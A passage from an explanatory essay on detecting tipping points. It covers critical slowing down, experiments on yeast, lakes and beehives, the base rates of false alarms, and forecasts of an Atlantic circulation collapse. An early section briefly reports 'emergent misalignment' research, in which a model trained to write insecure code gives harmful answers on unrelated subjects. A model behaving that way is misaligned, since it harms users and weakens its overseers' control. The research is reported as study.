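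The same problem affects the debate about Anthropic's pace. In 2026 the company produced Claude Mythos, a family of larger models that scored well above its earlier models. Mowshowitz writes that the public models alone could be explained by one jump at Mythos with no change in the rate of progress, but that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fits the data quite well. *Over eight months of progress in two* reports speed-ups of 1.86 or 4.28 from the same index, depending on where the analyst places the break. A few data points aren't enough to distinguish a jump from a steeper slope. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also warn that the capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder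 to measure.

### Abrupt changes during training

A single model can also change abruptly while it is learning. In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues described a case they called "grokking". They trained small models on arithmetic problems and held some back as a test. The models soon memorised the training problems but kept failing the test. After many times more training, they learned the general rule and passed.

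Neel Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered one of these models in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). The mechanism for applying the general rule formed gradually while the test score stayed flat. The abrupt rise in the score was real, but it came only late in training, as the model discarded what it had memorised.

More recent studies have examined changes in behaviour that matter for safety. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues discovered "emergent misalignment", in which a model trained to do one narrow harmful thing, such as writing insecure computer code, also gives harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Edward Turner and colleagues, in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), traced this to a short stretch of training in which the direction of the learned change inside the model rotated sharply. Julian Arnold and Niels Lörch (2025) found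 that the model's behaviour shifted later than a spike in the size of the training signal would suggest.

These shifts are easier to undo than shifts in a lake. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that further training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore a misaligned model's good behaviour. This repair is possible only if someone notices the problem and still controls the training.

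## How could an approaching tipping point be detected?

A system close to its tipping point may look much as it always has. In the standard model, x falls only from 1.00 to 0.63 while the driver covers 99 per cent of the distance to the threshold. Most detection methods therefore test for critical slowing down, in which the system recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances. Physicists discovered this effect in magnets. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, credit Wissel with extending the idea to systems that approach a threshold like the one in the standard model.

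### What slower recovery does to the data

Suppose a small disturbance y pushes the system away from its resting state x*. Putting x = x* + y into the equation dx/dt = m + x − x³, and ignoring y² and y³ because they are tiny, gives

dy/dt = −λy, where λ = 3x*² − 1

The disturbance shrinks at the rate λ, so a fraction e^(−λt) of it remains after time t. At the threshold, λ is zero and the disturbance no longer shrinks.

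Researchers rarely get to push a lake and time its recovery, but the weather pushes it constantly. Let σ be the strength of these random shocks. Over a short time Δt, recovery removes a share 2λΔt of the variance, and new shocks add σ²Δt. The two balance when

variance = σ²/(2λ)

Slower recovery also makes successive readings more alike. After one time unit, a share e^(−λ) of today's deviation remains, and the shocks that arrive in between have nothing to do with it. The correlation between readings one time unit apart is therefore e^(−λ). Clarke, Huntingford and colleagues (2026), in *Conditions for Skilful Spatial and Temporal Tipping Point Early Warning Signals*, derive both formulas for a rescaled version of the same equation. On the upper state they give these values:

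| Driver m | Distance covered to the threshold | Recovery rate λ | Correlation | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2.0 | 0.14 | 0.25σ² |
| −0.20 | 52% | 1.3 | 0.27 | 0.38σ² |
| −0.30 | 78% | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.58σ² |
| −0.38 | 99% | 0.19 | 0.83 | 2.6σ² |

Most of the rise in variance comes close to the threshold. The variance grows by 0.33σ² over the first 78 per cent of the distance to the threshold and by about six times as much over the next 21 per cent. Near the threshold, the system covers three-quarters of the remaining distance before the variance doubles.

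The last and clearest part of the rise may never appear in the data. At m = −0.38, with the noise strength Clarke and colleagues used (σ = 0.03), x typically strays about 0.05 from its resting state, and the hilltop is only 0.11 away. An ordinary run of random pushes in that direction would soon carry the system over.

Researchers usually track both statistics because the variance can rise without any slowing. If storms become twice as strong and nothing else changes, the variance quadruples, but the correlation stays the same because its formula does not contain σ. A rise in both is better evidence of slowing, though not proof, since the weather itself may become more persistent.

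### The procedure on real data

Researchers first remove the long-term trend from the data. Otherwise, if a lake slowly got murkier over ten years, that drift would count as variance. This step takes some judgement, because subtracting a curve that follows the data too closely also removes the slow fluctuations that carry the signal.

Researchers then compute the variance and correlation inside a moving window. The window might start with the first half of the readings, then cover the same number starting one reading later, and so on. A short window gives noisy estimates, while a long one blurs the change they are looking for.

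The next step is to test whether the rise in the indicators could be due to chance. Clarke and colleagues fitted a straight line to each indicator and compared its slope with the slopes of 1,000 scrambled versions of the same series. If only 20 of those rose as steeply, chance would be an unlikely explanation. Many researchers use Kendall's τ instead of the slope. It is 1 if an indicator rises at every step and close to 0 if it goes up and down at random.

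Masuda (2026), in *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone*, points out that nobody knows how high τ must be to signal a tipping point. Steadily increasing noise can bring τ close to 1 even when no tipping point is near. Masuda's method instead fits the rise in variance with both a straight line and a curve that shoots up at some future value of the driver. It raises an alarm once the curve has fitted much better than the line three times in a row.

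In one simulated run with a threshold at about 3.08, the alarm came at 2.70, and the curve placed the threshold at 3.19. The method gave an alarm before the threshold in all 100 runs. The earliest alarms, those before 2.4, came with the least accurate predictions, which placed the threshold far too low. Masuda's simulations supplied 100 readings at each value of the driver, all taken after the system had settled, and few real records can match that.

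Finally, researchers need a comparison with a system they know to be safe. Clarke and colleagues could simulate thousands of systems whose driver stayed constant. A field ecologist might use a neighbouring lake that gets the same weather, but researchers studying the Atlantic have no comparable ocean to use.

The whole procedure rests on several assumptions:

- The driver changes slowly compared with the system's recovery. In Clarke and colleagues' simulations, indicators based on time worked only if the system responded at least ten times as fast as the driver changed, and some choices of window raised this to more than a hundred times. *Rate of forcing and the forecastability of critical transitions* adds that a fast driver also leaves a shorter record to analyse.
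- The shocks are small. A large one can tip the system while recovery is still fast.
- The measured variable takes part in the slowing. A lake's water may recover more and more slowly while some unrelated quantity, such as its water level, behaves as usual.
- There are enough readings. With 50 readings one time unit apart, an estimate of the variance is typically off by about 20 per cent at m = 0. At m = −0.38 the readings are so alike that 50 of them carry as much information as nine independent ones, and the typical error is about 46 per cent.

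The warning signs also appear only if the valley flattens. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes describe models in which the changing driver narrows the valley instead, so its sides get steeper as the safe region shrinks. The system then recovers faster before it tips, and its variance and correlation both fall.

### Yeast on the edge of extinction

The cleanest test comes from brewer's yeast, which Dai, Vorselen and colleagues grew in sucrose for *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point* (2012). Yeast cells break down sucrose outside their walls, so each cell lives partly on sugar released by its neighbours, and a population that gets too sparse dies out. Every day the researchers moved a small part of each culture into fresh liquid. At a dilution factor of 750, they transferred one cell in 750, so a higher factor works like a higher death rate.

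At dilution factors between 500 and 1,600, dense populations survived while sparse ones went extinct under the same conditions. At higher factors, every population collapsed. Dai and colleagues thus located the tipping point by experiment, which earlier laboratory tests of warning signals had not done. They also exposed some populations to very salty water for a day. Those at low dilution factors recovered, and those at higher ones died.

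The warning signs appeared well before the factor reached 1,600. The fluctuations in population density began to grow at a factor of about 1,000, and their standard deviation eventually more than doubled. Above 1,200, the time over which readings stayed correlated rose from less than two days to more than a week. These results roughly agree, because recovery 3.5 times as slow should make the variance 3.5 times as large and the standard deviation 1.9 times as large. Other researchers had proposed skewness, a measure of how lopsided the fluctuations are, as a warning signal, but it showed no systematic change.

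The experiment confirms the theory better than it shows how to issue a warning. Dai and colleagues kept each population at a fixed dilution factor and computed the statistics from at least 46 replicate populations over five days. Anyone who monitors a fishery has only one population to measure, and the conditions driving it toward a tipping point keep changing.

Researchers who can disturb a system can measure its recovery directly. *Rate of recovery from perturbations as a means to forecast future stability* did this with yeast past the tipping point, where every population was dying out. At dilution factors from 1,800 down to 1,600, the populations changed most slowly around a density of about 39,000 cells per microlitre. This was the forecast for the density at which a stable living population would first become possible again as conditions improved. The same slowing might therefore help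 people work out how to restore a system after it collapses.

### Experiments on whole lakes

Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011), in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, tested the idea in a lake. The lake held many small fish that eat zooplankton, the tiny animals that graze on algae, but only 39 adult largemouth bass, which eat the small fish. The researchers added 12 bass in July 2008 and 30 more in the summer of 2009, and about 1,300 young bass hatched in 2009. The small fish hid in the shallows or bunched together, and their numbers fell. By August 2010 the lake resembled the neighbouring lake, which the researchers had left alone and where bass had dominated throughout.

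Floating sensors measured chlorophyll every five minutes in both lakes. Carpenter and colleagues calculated variance and recovery rate from the previous 28 days of daily values. In the lake with the added bass, variance was high for most of the 2009 season, and the recovery rate stayed close to zero for most of July. The neighbouring lake had the same weather, so weather could not easily explain the difference.

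These signals appeared more than a year before the food web had finished changing. That does not amount to a year of lead time, because the change was already under way and the experiment did not test whether removing bass at that point would have stopped it. Carpenter and colleagues also say their conditions were ideal, since they changed the driver slowly relative to the lifespan of plankton, took readings very often, and had an untouched lake next door for comparison.

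Later experiments used fertiliser to turn clear lakes green, which is closer to the problem lake managers face. *Time scale of resilience loss* describes one from 2015 in Michigan's Peter Lake and Paul Lake, which were a single lake until people built an earth dam between them. Researchers added phosphorus and nitrogen to Peter Lake every day from the beginning of June. Paul Lake served as the comparison because its water flows into Peter Lake, so the added nutrients did not reach it.

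In *Early warnings of cyanobacterial blooms in lakes* (2017), Wilkinson, Carpenter and colleagues report on six such whole-lake fertilisations, five of which led to blooms. They tracked the standard deviation and correlation of algal pigments and dissolved oxygen, and counted a warning when these departed substantially from the values in an untouched lake. At least one indicator gave a warning before the bloom peaked in all but one case, and larger blooms produced more warnings.

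The warnings came between 1 and 61 days ahead. A warning of 61 days leaves enough time to cut the supply of nutrients, but one day is barely enough to close a beach. "At least one indicator" is also a lenient standard, because if four independent indicators each had a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm, at least one would give a false alarm 34 per cent of the time.

### Spatial patterns in place of long records

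A long record is often the hardest thing to get. Forest ecologists may have twenty years of satellite images when they need two hundred, but each image covers thousands of patches of forest. If the patches are alike and hardly affect each other, they behave like separate balls in the same valley. As the valley flattens, the balls spread out, and a single image shows how far. Spatial indicators measure this spread, or how alike neighbouring patches are, at one moment.

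Clarke and colleagues compared spatial and time-based indicators in a model of ten linked places. With weak links, the spatial indicators still had some skill when the driver changed about as fast as the system could respond, roughly ten times the fastest rate at which the time-based indicators worked. With strong links, all the places moved together, so differences between them gave no warning.

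Whether generic indicators work for a part of the climate depends partly on how quickly it responds. Clarke and colleagues divided estimates of how long each part takes to tip by 50 years, a rough timescale for current warming. The ratios were 0.3 to 6 for the AMOC, 1 to 4 for the Amazon and 20 to 300 for the Greenland ice sheet. Indicators based on time need a ratio below about 0.1, and spatial indicators need one of about 1 or less. Forests suit spatial indicators because distant patches affect each other little, but the Amazon is at the edge of the usable range. Spatial indicators suit the AMOC less well because an ocean circulation tends to change as a whole. If these crude estimates are right, neither kind of indicator is reliable for the AMOC.

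The best field test again comes from a fertilised lake, where researchers mapped the cyanobacteria in fine detail by driving a mobile sensor across the water. *Spatial early warning signals in a lake manipulation* (2017) reports that spatial variance and correlation changed as predicted before the bloom, but not in an unfertilised comparison lake.

Many systems are less uniform than lake water. Masuda (2026), in *A theory of spatial early warning signals for tipping points*, shows that the variance across a network is the sum of two parts. One comes from random fluctuations and grows near the threshold. The other comes from permanent differences between nodes, such as a busy airport and a quiet one, and may rise or fall as the driver changes. In simulations on five networks, including a 4,941-node map of the US power grid, the same indicator could reverse direction when Masuda switched to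 a different driver. Subtracting each node's normal value first makes the variance more reliable, but this requires values recorded while the system was far from the threshold.

### Indicators that use knowledge of the system

Critical slowing down is supposed to work as a warning sign even when no one understands the system that is about to tip. People who do understand the system may do better by monitoring the process that keeps it in its current state, such as the formation of dense water that sustains the AMOC.

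Algal blooms in lakes are a more modest example. *Ecosystem metabolism as an early warning indicator of lake algal blooms* (Tassone, Foster and colleagues, 2026) used monitoring data from eight US lakes to estimate photosynthesis and respiration, the processes by which a lake's organisms produce and consume organic matter. Warning statistics based on these estimates detected 86 per cent of blooms. Fixed alarm levels detected more blooms than Kendall's τ, detected them earlier and gave fewer false alarms. But the main warning indicators were ordinary measurements, especially water temperature and chlorophyll, so more elaborate indicators should be shown to outperform these before they receive funding.

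Detecting rate-induced tipping requires a signal other than slowing, because the system may remain stable at every moment and still fall behind its moving resting state. Nathaniel, Roesch and colleagues (2026), in *Koopman Early Warning Signals for Bifurcation and Rate-Induced Tipping*, try to measure this lag. Their method describes a system's behaviour as a small set of simple patterns, each of which grows, fades or oscillates at a fixed rate, and then checks how well these patterns predict the next step. For rate-induced tipping, the method also uses the driver's history. The warning signal is the size of the prediction error, which grows when the system stops keeping up.

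The method was tested on four textbook models and then on a simple model of the AMOC, using pulses of fresh water that had the same shape but arrived at different speeds. The variance rose whether or not the circulation tipped, so it was of little use, but the new indicator rose much faster in the runs that tipped.

The harder test used the ten GISS simulations. The AMOC collapsed in two of them and stayed strong in the other eight. Nathaniel and colleagues supplied the flow of sea ice through the Denmark Strait, between Greenland and Iceland, as the driver. The correlation of AMOC readings gave no consistent warning. The new indicator rose markedly around 2150 in the two runs that collapsed and stayed low in the others.

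This is promising, but there are only two collapses to judge it by. Nathaniel and colleagues chose the sea-ice flow because earlier work on the same simulations had already linked it to the collapse, and other choices worked less well. The runs began to separate sometime after 2090, so part of the signal in 2150 may be the collapse itself. Nathaniel and colleagues also acknowledge that a rise in their indicator is hard to interpret without runs that don't tip. For the real Atlantic, those runs would have to come from a model.

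### Learning from simulated collapses

With machine learning, researchers don't have to choose a statistic. They simulate many systems, some of which tip, and train a neural network to predict from the earlier part of each record whether the system will tip. They then apply the network to a real record. The network can use any pattern that helps, including ones nobody has named.

*From trends to optimized forecasts* (2026), a review of warning methods, reports that such networks detect more tipping events than indicators of slowing do, with fewer false alarms and potentially earlier warning. They are less reliable, and still prone to false alarms, on systems unlike those in their training data. This is a serious weakness for rare catastrophes, because nobody can check whether the simulations resembled the real system until it tips. A network may also output a probability of 1 long before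 anything happens, which is hard to justify for a system unlike any it was trained on.

Another method trains a model on one particular system. *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?* (2026) describes models that are trained on a system's behaviour at known values of the driver and then simulate the system at values the driver has not yet reached. Lake managers could in principle use such a model to estimate the effect of 20 per cent more phosphorus. But this is extrapolation, and data from a lake that has always been clear may contain little information about how it behaves when murky.

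Several recent methods try to cover rate-induced tipping as well. One approach is to include simulated examples of it in the training data. Another is in-context learning, in which a trained model adapts to a new system using examples in its input, without further training. *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (2026) uses in-context learning because indicators of slowing may fail when the driver changes quickly. According to *From trends to optimized forecasts*, in-context learning lets models trained only on bifurcation-induced tipping handle rate-induced and noise-induced tipping with "reasonable skill". For noise-induced tipping, models can only recognise that a system has become vulnerable or has already begun to tip, because its past record doesn't show when the next random shock, such as a storm, will come.

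## How often do early warnings fail?

Early warning signals worked well in yeast and in fertilised lakes, where researchers controlled the driver and had a safe population or lake for comparison. Results from ordinary monitoring data are much worse. Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, asked three questions about one proposed signal, the temperature inside a beehive:

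- Can the system tip in a way that produces a signal?
- Can anyone see that signal in the data they are likely to have?
- Does it separate the cases that collapse from the cases that don't?

A signal can pass the first two tests and still be nearly useless. If variance rises before every collapse but also in most healthy hives, a beekeeper learns almost nothing from a rise.

### Ten beehives

Colonies infested with the mite *Varroa destructor* can collapse within a year or two. For the first test, Proverbio and colleagues analysed three models of a colony driven by the death rate of foraging bees. All three have a threshold, and recovery slows as the colony approaches it, so a warning signal should exist. But as the death rate rises, the colony shrinks smoothly to nothing instead of jumping at the threshold as in the standard model.

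For the second test, they simulated a colony at ten death rates and checked whether variance and autocorrelation (the similarity of successive readings) rose from one rate to the next. With 365 days of data, they found no lasting signal, however often they sampled the colony. Lasting signals appeared only after about 1,600 days at each death rate, or about 44 years across all ten.

The third test used real hives in northern Italy in 2018. Five colonies received treatment against mites and five did not. The two groups stood four kilometres apart, so they had the same weather but exchanged few mites. All five treated colonies survived, and four of the five untreated colonies collapsed. Sensors recorded the temperature every 20 minutes from August to November. Bees keep the hive at about 35°C in summer, so a falling temperature may mean the colony is weakening.

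Proverbio and colleagues scored each indicator by how well its trend separated the colonies that collapsed from those that survived. A perfect indicator scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. A score below 0.5 means the warning signal was stronger in the survivors.

| Indicator | Daily averages | Readings every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

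The plain average did best, which makes sense for a colony that shrinks steadily. But with four collapses and six survivors, an indicator with no predictive value would typically score about 0.2 above or below 0.5 by chance, so even 0.66 is compatible with guessing. The study is stronger evidence against a highly reliable signal, because an indicator with a true score of 0.9 would rarely score 0.53, even in a sample this small.

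The alarms performed worse than the scores suggest. Proverbio and colleagues set the alarm for mean temperature at the level that worked best in hindsight and required the signal to last five days. With 20-minute readings, the alarm went off in all ten hives, including the six whose colonies survived. With daily averages, it still went off in those six and missed two of the four colonies that collapsed.

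One reason is that every hive cools as winter approaches. Temperature is also a poor measure of the number of bees, since some colonies shrank for weeks while their hives stayed warm. Proverbio and colleagues still think an imperfect alert a month early could help a beekeeper. That may be true, but if the alarm goes off in every hive, the beekeeper could just as well treat every hive without it.

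### Testing the signals on lakes

Ten hives are a small sample, and lakes offer much longer records. In *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) studied plankton in nine lakes and first identified which abrupt changes were true tipping points. They counted a change only if the data showed a break over time and a break in the response to temperature and nutrients, and if the measurements formed two clusters.

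Each lake had one record for its phytoplankton (algae and similar organisms) and one for its zooplankton. Only four of these 18 records passed, each from a different lake. In Lake Washington, for example, the phytoplankton seem to have tipped, while the zooplankton changed abruptly in some other way. O'Brien and colleagues call these four a best guess, because a steep but reversible response can look much like tipping.

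They then tried several warning methods on 286 series for individual groups of plankton, of which 44 came before a tipping point and 242 did not. Some methods used the usual moving window, and others used an expanding window, which keeps all earlier readings as it adds new ones.

| Method | Chance of a correct verdict, monthly data | Yearly data |
|---|---|---|
| Several series combined, expanding window | 0.59 | 0.71 |
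| One series, expanding window | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Several series combined, moving window | About 0.5 | About 0.5 |
| One series, moving window | About 0.5 | 0.29 |
| EWSNet, a neural network | About 0.41 | About 0.41 |

These figures overstate how well the methods work, because O'Brien and colleagues chose the data-cleaning procedure for each method that performed best on the lakes that tipped. Even the best result, 0.71, has a 95 per cent range of 0.47 to 0.87, which includes the result expected by chance.

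EWSNet's average combines results from two versions that failed in opposite ways. In yearly data, one version correctly classified 88 per cent of the series that were about to tip but only 6 per cent of the safe ones, because it gave a warning for almost every series. A second version, trained on differently scaled data, correctly classified 8 per cent of the tipping series and 97 per cent of the safe ones. EWSNet's developers recommend retraining the network for each system, but O'Brien and colleagues did not do this because they wanted to know whether it works without special knowledge of a lake.

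Early-warning indicators often failed even in lakes where ecologists had good reasons to suspect a tipping point. *Evaluating early-warning indicators of critical transitions in natural aquatic ecosystems* (Gsell, Scharfenberger and colleagues, 2016) examined 16 records from five such lakes, using measurements closely tied to the suspected mechanism. It tested four indicators on each record: autocorrelation, standard deviation, skewness, and the strength of slow fluctuations relative to fast ones. In 44 per cent of the 64 combinations of record and indicator, the indicator failed to change as the theory predicts. Only three of the 64 trends were significant in most comparisons with simulated records from stable systems.

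At least one indicator gave the expected signal in 14 of the 16 records, sometimes more than ten years ahead, but chance alone could produce that count. Autocorrelation and the slow-to-fast ratio rose in the same ten records, so the four indicators amount to roughly three. If three independent indicators each had a 50% chance of giving the expected signal, at least one would be expected to do so in 14 of 16 records.

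One of the five was Lake Veluwe, where the evidence of hysteresis is unusually good. Gsell and colleagues measured the murkiness caused by things other than algae, and on that measure all four indicators failed to warn that the lake was about to switch back to clear water. Results had been better in the fertilised lakes, probably in part because researchers took readings there far more often.

### What an alarm is worth

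How much to trust an alarm also depends on how rare tipping is. Suppose 5 per cent of systems are about to tip, and a test catches 80 per cent of them but also goes off in 20 per cent of the others. For 1,000 systems, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| About to tip | 40 | 10 |
| Not about to tip | 190 | 760 |

Of the 230 alarms, 40 are true, or about 17 per cent. The test is still informative, because an alarm more than triples the initial 5 per cent probability of tipping, and the absence of an alarm lowers it to 1.3 per cent. But someone who hears that the test "detects 80 per cent of tipping points" will probably expect most of its alarms to be true. For half of them to be true, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 20 per cent to about 4 per cent.

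The first version of EWSNet had a high detection rate but was no better than random selection at picking out the series that tip. At its yearly success rates, it would raise about 39 true alarms and 227 false ones on the 286 plankton series. About 15 per cent of its alarms would be true, which is also the share of tipping series in the whole collection.

Researchers can easily miss this problem if they study only systems that they know collapsed. In the example, they would find 40 alarms among the 50 systems that tipped, but would not see the 190 false alarms. Proverbio and colleagues connect this to the "prosecutor's fallacy", in which a lawyer treats the chance that an innocent person would match the evidence as the chance that the accused is innocent. The corresponding mistake here is to treat the share of collapses that followed a signal as the share of signals that precede a collapse.

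Studying only systems known to have collapsed can also produce false warning signals. Suppose many identical systems have constant resilience, and a few tip because several bad shocks happen to arrive close together. Just before they tip, those few will have drifted in one direction, so each system's last readings will resemble one another and spread further from its average. Someone who studied only these records could find rising autocorrelation and variance even though no system had lost resilience. To avoid both errors, a test needs records from systems that survived, like the treated hives and the 242 plankton series.

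### Why alarms go off without a tipping point

Recovery slows whenever the processes that restore a system get weaker, even if they never fail. Rietkerk and colleagues showed this with the two versions of their simple AMOC model, one that tips and one that declines smoothly. As they added fresh water, autocorrelation and variance rose significantly in both. A third indicator, designed to estimate the recovery rate more directly, also gave a false alarm in the version that declines smoothly.

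A version of the standard equation that can't tip, because damping outweighs amplification, shows why:

dx/dt = m − 0.5x − x³

A small disturbance fades at the rate 0.5 + 3x². As m falls from 1.5 to 0, the resting state moves from x = 1 to x = 0, and the recovery rate drops from 3.5 to 0.5. The variance becomes seven times as large, and the correlation between readings one time unit apart rises from 0.03 to 0.61. If m kept falling below 0, recovery would speed up again and the system would keep changing smoothly, but anyone who watched only these statistics could reasonably expect a collapse.

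Changes in measurement can produce a warning signal even when the system hasn't changed. Old ocean records have many gaps, and Rietkerk and colleagues note that one widely used dataset fills them with the average for 1971 to 2000. If half of the early values at a location are this average, the early variance will be about half its true value. The measured variance then roughly doubles as readings from ships and buoys fill the gaps.

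Gaps of this kind can affect the two main indicators differently. In one of Rietkerk and colleagues' examples, the number of readings grows over time, so the variance rises while the autocorrelation falls. In another, each value is an average of more and more separate records, so the variance falls while the autocorrelation rises. Requiring both indicators to rise would therefore prevent some false alarms, but not all. Both rose in a third example, where the instrument recorded a growing trend only once the trend passed a certain level.

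### Why a warning may not appear

A system close to tipping can also show no warning because people are measuring the wrong thing. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2026) analyses a measurement that mixes two fluctuations, one that grows near the threshold and one unrelated to it. The growing fluctuation always dominates the measurement eventually, but possibly too late to be useful.

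The standard model gives a rough idea of how late a warning can come. Suppose people raise an alarm when the measured variance is 50 per cent above its value at m = 0. If they measure x alone, the alarm comes about halfway to the threshold. If their measurement also includes an unrelated fluctuation with ten times the variance x had at m = 0, the alarm comes after about 97 per cent of the distance. By then a run of ordinary shocks may already have tipped the system. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen conclude that the absence of a signal is no evidence that a system is far from tipping.

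*Predicting tipping points* (Lohmann, 2026) reports that in several models the most obvious measurement of the AMOC, its strength (the volume of water it carries), gives no early warning before the circulation collapses. Other studies searched a simulated collapse for places and variables whose fluctuations grew beforehand, and found about as many whose fluctuations shrank. With so many candidates, a researcher could always find some that appear to give a warning.

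Warnings can also come too late when the driver changes quickly. Lohmann simulated a system like the standard model and pushed the driver quickly through its threshold. Across 10,000 runs, the variance and autocorrelation rose clearly only long after the driver had passed the threshold. In a single run, which is all anyone has for the real climate, the rise was much weaker because removing the trend also removed part of the signal.

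### Forecasting the collapse of the AMOC

All these difficulties affect the AMOC, the best-known case in which people have tried to make a real forecast from the signals. *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse* (Boulton, Allison and Lenton, 2014) found signals up to 250 years before a collapse in a detailed climate model, but only after about 550 years of monitoring. Scientists have measured the real circulation continuously only since 2004.

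Researchers therefore use older records instead. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, who later described hidden signals, made the best-known forecast in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (2023). They subtracted twice the global average from northern Atlantic sea surface temperatures between 1870 and 2020 to remove the effect of global warming. They then calculated variance and autocorrelation in 50-year windows and found that both had been above their earlier range since about 1970.

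They then estimated a date. They assumed that the AMOC follows an equation with the same kind of threshold as the standard model, and that its driver has moved towards the threshold at a constant speed since it began to move. Fitting this equation to the temperatures gave an estimated collapse around 2057 if emissions continued as usual. The preprint had a 95 per cent range of 2034 to 2128. Scimex's *The Atlantic Ocean current could collapse by 2050* gives the range in the published version as 2025 to 2095, which ends 33 years earlier.

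Both ranges also leave out the possibility that the equation is wrong. Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, tried the forecasting method on 10,000 simulated records from a system that cannot tip. The method still gave a tipping date every time, because it assumes that a tipping point exists. Two simpler methods, which extend the trend in an indicator until it reaches the threshold, gave a date in about three-quarters and about half of the cases.

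The dates can be wrong even when the system does tip. The method predicted a collapse too early if the random shocks became more persistent over time, and too late if measurement errors shrank. It also assumes that the driver changes steadily, which is doubtful for the coming decades. The warming effect of CO₂ has risen roughly in a straight line since 1850, but Ben-Yami and colleagues say it would keep doing so only under an extreme scenario of growing fossil fuel use. They conclude that the uncertainties are too large to give any date, even if we were sure that a tipping point is coming.

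This criticism leaves open whether the rise in the indicators means anything. Boers (2026) looked for the same rise in 27 climate models' simulations of 1850 to 2014. None showed slowing in the sea temperature index, although the real ocean does. In most of the models, the AMOC was not losing stability either. Boers argues that if some other process could have produced the signal, it should have appeared in at least one model, so the real signal probably comes from a change in the AMOC.

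The mismatch has two other possible explanations. The models may leave out some process that affects sea temperatures but has little to do with the AMOC. The real signal may also come partly from changes in how people measured the ocean, since a simulated ocean has no missing years and no switch from buckets to buoys. Boers also found that in some models, some runs showed slowing in the AMOC while others did not, even though every run of a model has the same physics, and we can observe only one run of the real ocean.

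Indicators based on the physics of the AMOC may do better. In *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024) simulated a collapse and found that the usual statistics gave different results depending on which years they analysed. They proposed tracking how much fresh water the AMOC carries across the southern edge of the Atlantic, an amount that reached a minimum before the simulated collapse. By this measure, the real AMOC is heading towards a tipping point. But they derived the indicator from one model, in which they caused the collapse by adding fresh water, and a collapse caused by warming may work differently.

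### What 61 experts agreed on

In June 2026, 61 researchers from 11 countries met to discuss the evidence. *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports broad agreement among them that statistical early warning signals are "not yet fit for purpose" in the real world. They were worried about false alarms, and thought the signals reveal too little without a deeper physical understanding of the ocean. They also agreed that the AMOC will weaken as the climate warms, but that the record of direct measurements, about 20 years long, is too short to distinguish this weakening from natural swings.

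They disagreed about whether the AMOC has weakened since 1850, and about whether sea temperatures in the northern Atlantic are a reliable guide to its strength, as the 2023 forecast assumes. Most considered it plausible that the circulation has more than one stable state, but they were split over whether warming under realistic emissions could tip it from one to another.

There is serious evidence both for and against an abrupt collapse of the AMOC. *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility* reports that models of every level of complexity can produce an abrupt and irreversible weakening if researchers add enough fresh water. It also notes that recent work has found new mechanisms that should stabilise the AMOC, and that the IPCC's last assessment found no abrupt collapse before 2100 in any of the models it used. But the Potsdam Institute (2025) reports that the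 circulation could shut down after 2100 under high emissions.

Weakening and tipping are easy to confuse. A study published in spring 2026 projected that the AMOC would lose 51 per cent of its strength by 2100, but it did not estimate the probability of tipping. Some news reports misreported the figure as a more than 50 per cent chance that the AMOC will tip this century, as climatetippingpoints.info's *News Explainer* (2026) points out. A circulation could lose half its strength gradually and recover if the climate cooled, or it could pass a tipping point while still fairly strong.

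People who disagree about whether the AMOC can tip should also draw different conclusions from the same signal. Suppose the sea temperature signal were as informative as the test in the base-rate example, which goes off four times as often in systems that are about to tip as in others. Someone who had put the probability of an approaching tipping point at 5 per cent should raise it to 17 per cent, and someone who had put it at 50 per cent should raise it to 80 per cent. Both would have reasoned correctly, but the gap between their estimates would have grown from 45 to 63 percentage points.

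Nobody knows how informative the real signal is. Lohmann points out that forecasters of earthquakes and market crashes can check their methods against past events, but that no one can do this for human-caused climate tipping points. Researchers can instead test their methods on collapses simulated by climate models, and Lohmann recommends using these simulations to find measurements that physical theory also supports. This requires a realistic model of the AMOC, which generic warning signals were supposed to make unnecessary.

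## Can a crisis in human societies be detected in advance?

Unlike the Atlantic circulation, people might respond to a forecast of collapse, as a bank's customers might if they heard it was going to fail. People also hide what they think when honesty is dangerous. They change the rules after a crisis, as US regulators did after the flash crash, so the records from before and after come from markets with different rules. They also learn from crises, which can change how quickly they recover. *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* concludes that downturns made the surviving populations more resilient, possibly because people came to know their land better and shared that knowledge more widely.

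The records are also short. Daily prices for the Dow Jones index go back about 130 years and contain only a handful of great crashes, each with different causes. Global Tipping Points (2023), an assessment by climate researchers, adds that a warning signal is useful only if independent evidence shows that the system can tip. For many past societies, the collapse itself is the main evidence that they could collapse.

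### Farmers in Europe and the American Southwest

Archaeology provides much longer records, and the people it studies could not have reacted to a researcher's warning. In *European Neolithic societies showed early warning signals of population collapse*, Downey, Haas and Shennan (2016) studied farming populations between 8,000 and 4,000 years ago, many of which grew quickly and then crashed. There were no censuses, so the researchers estimated population from radiocarbon dates. Each date is a range of years with different probabilities. Adding up the probabilities from all the dates gives a curve that rises when people left more datable remains, presumably because there were more people.

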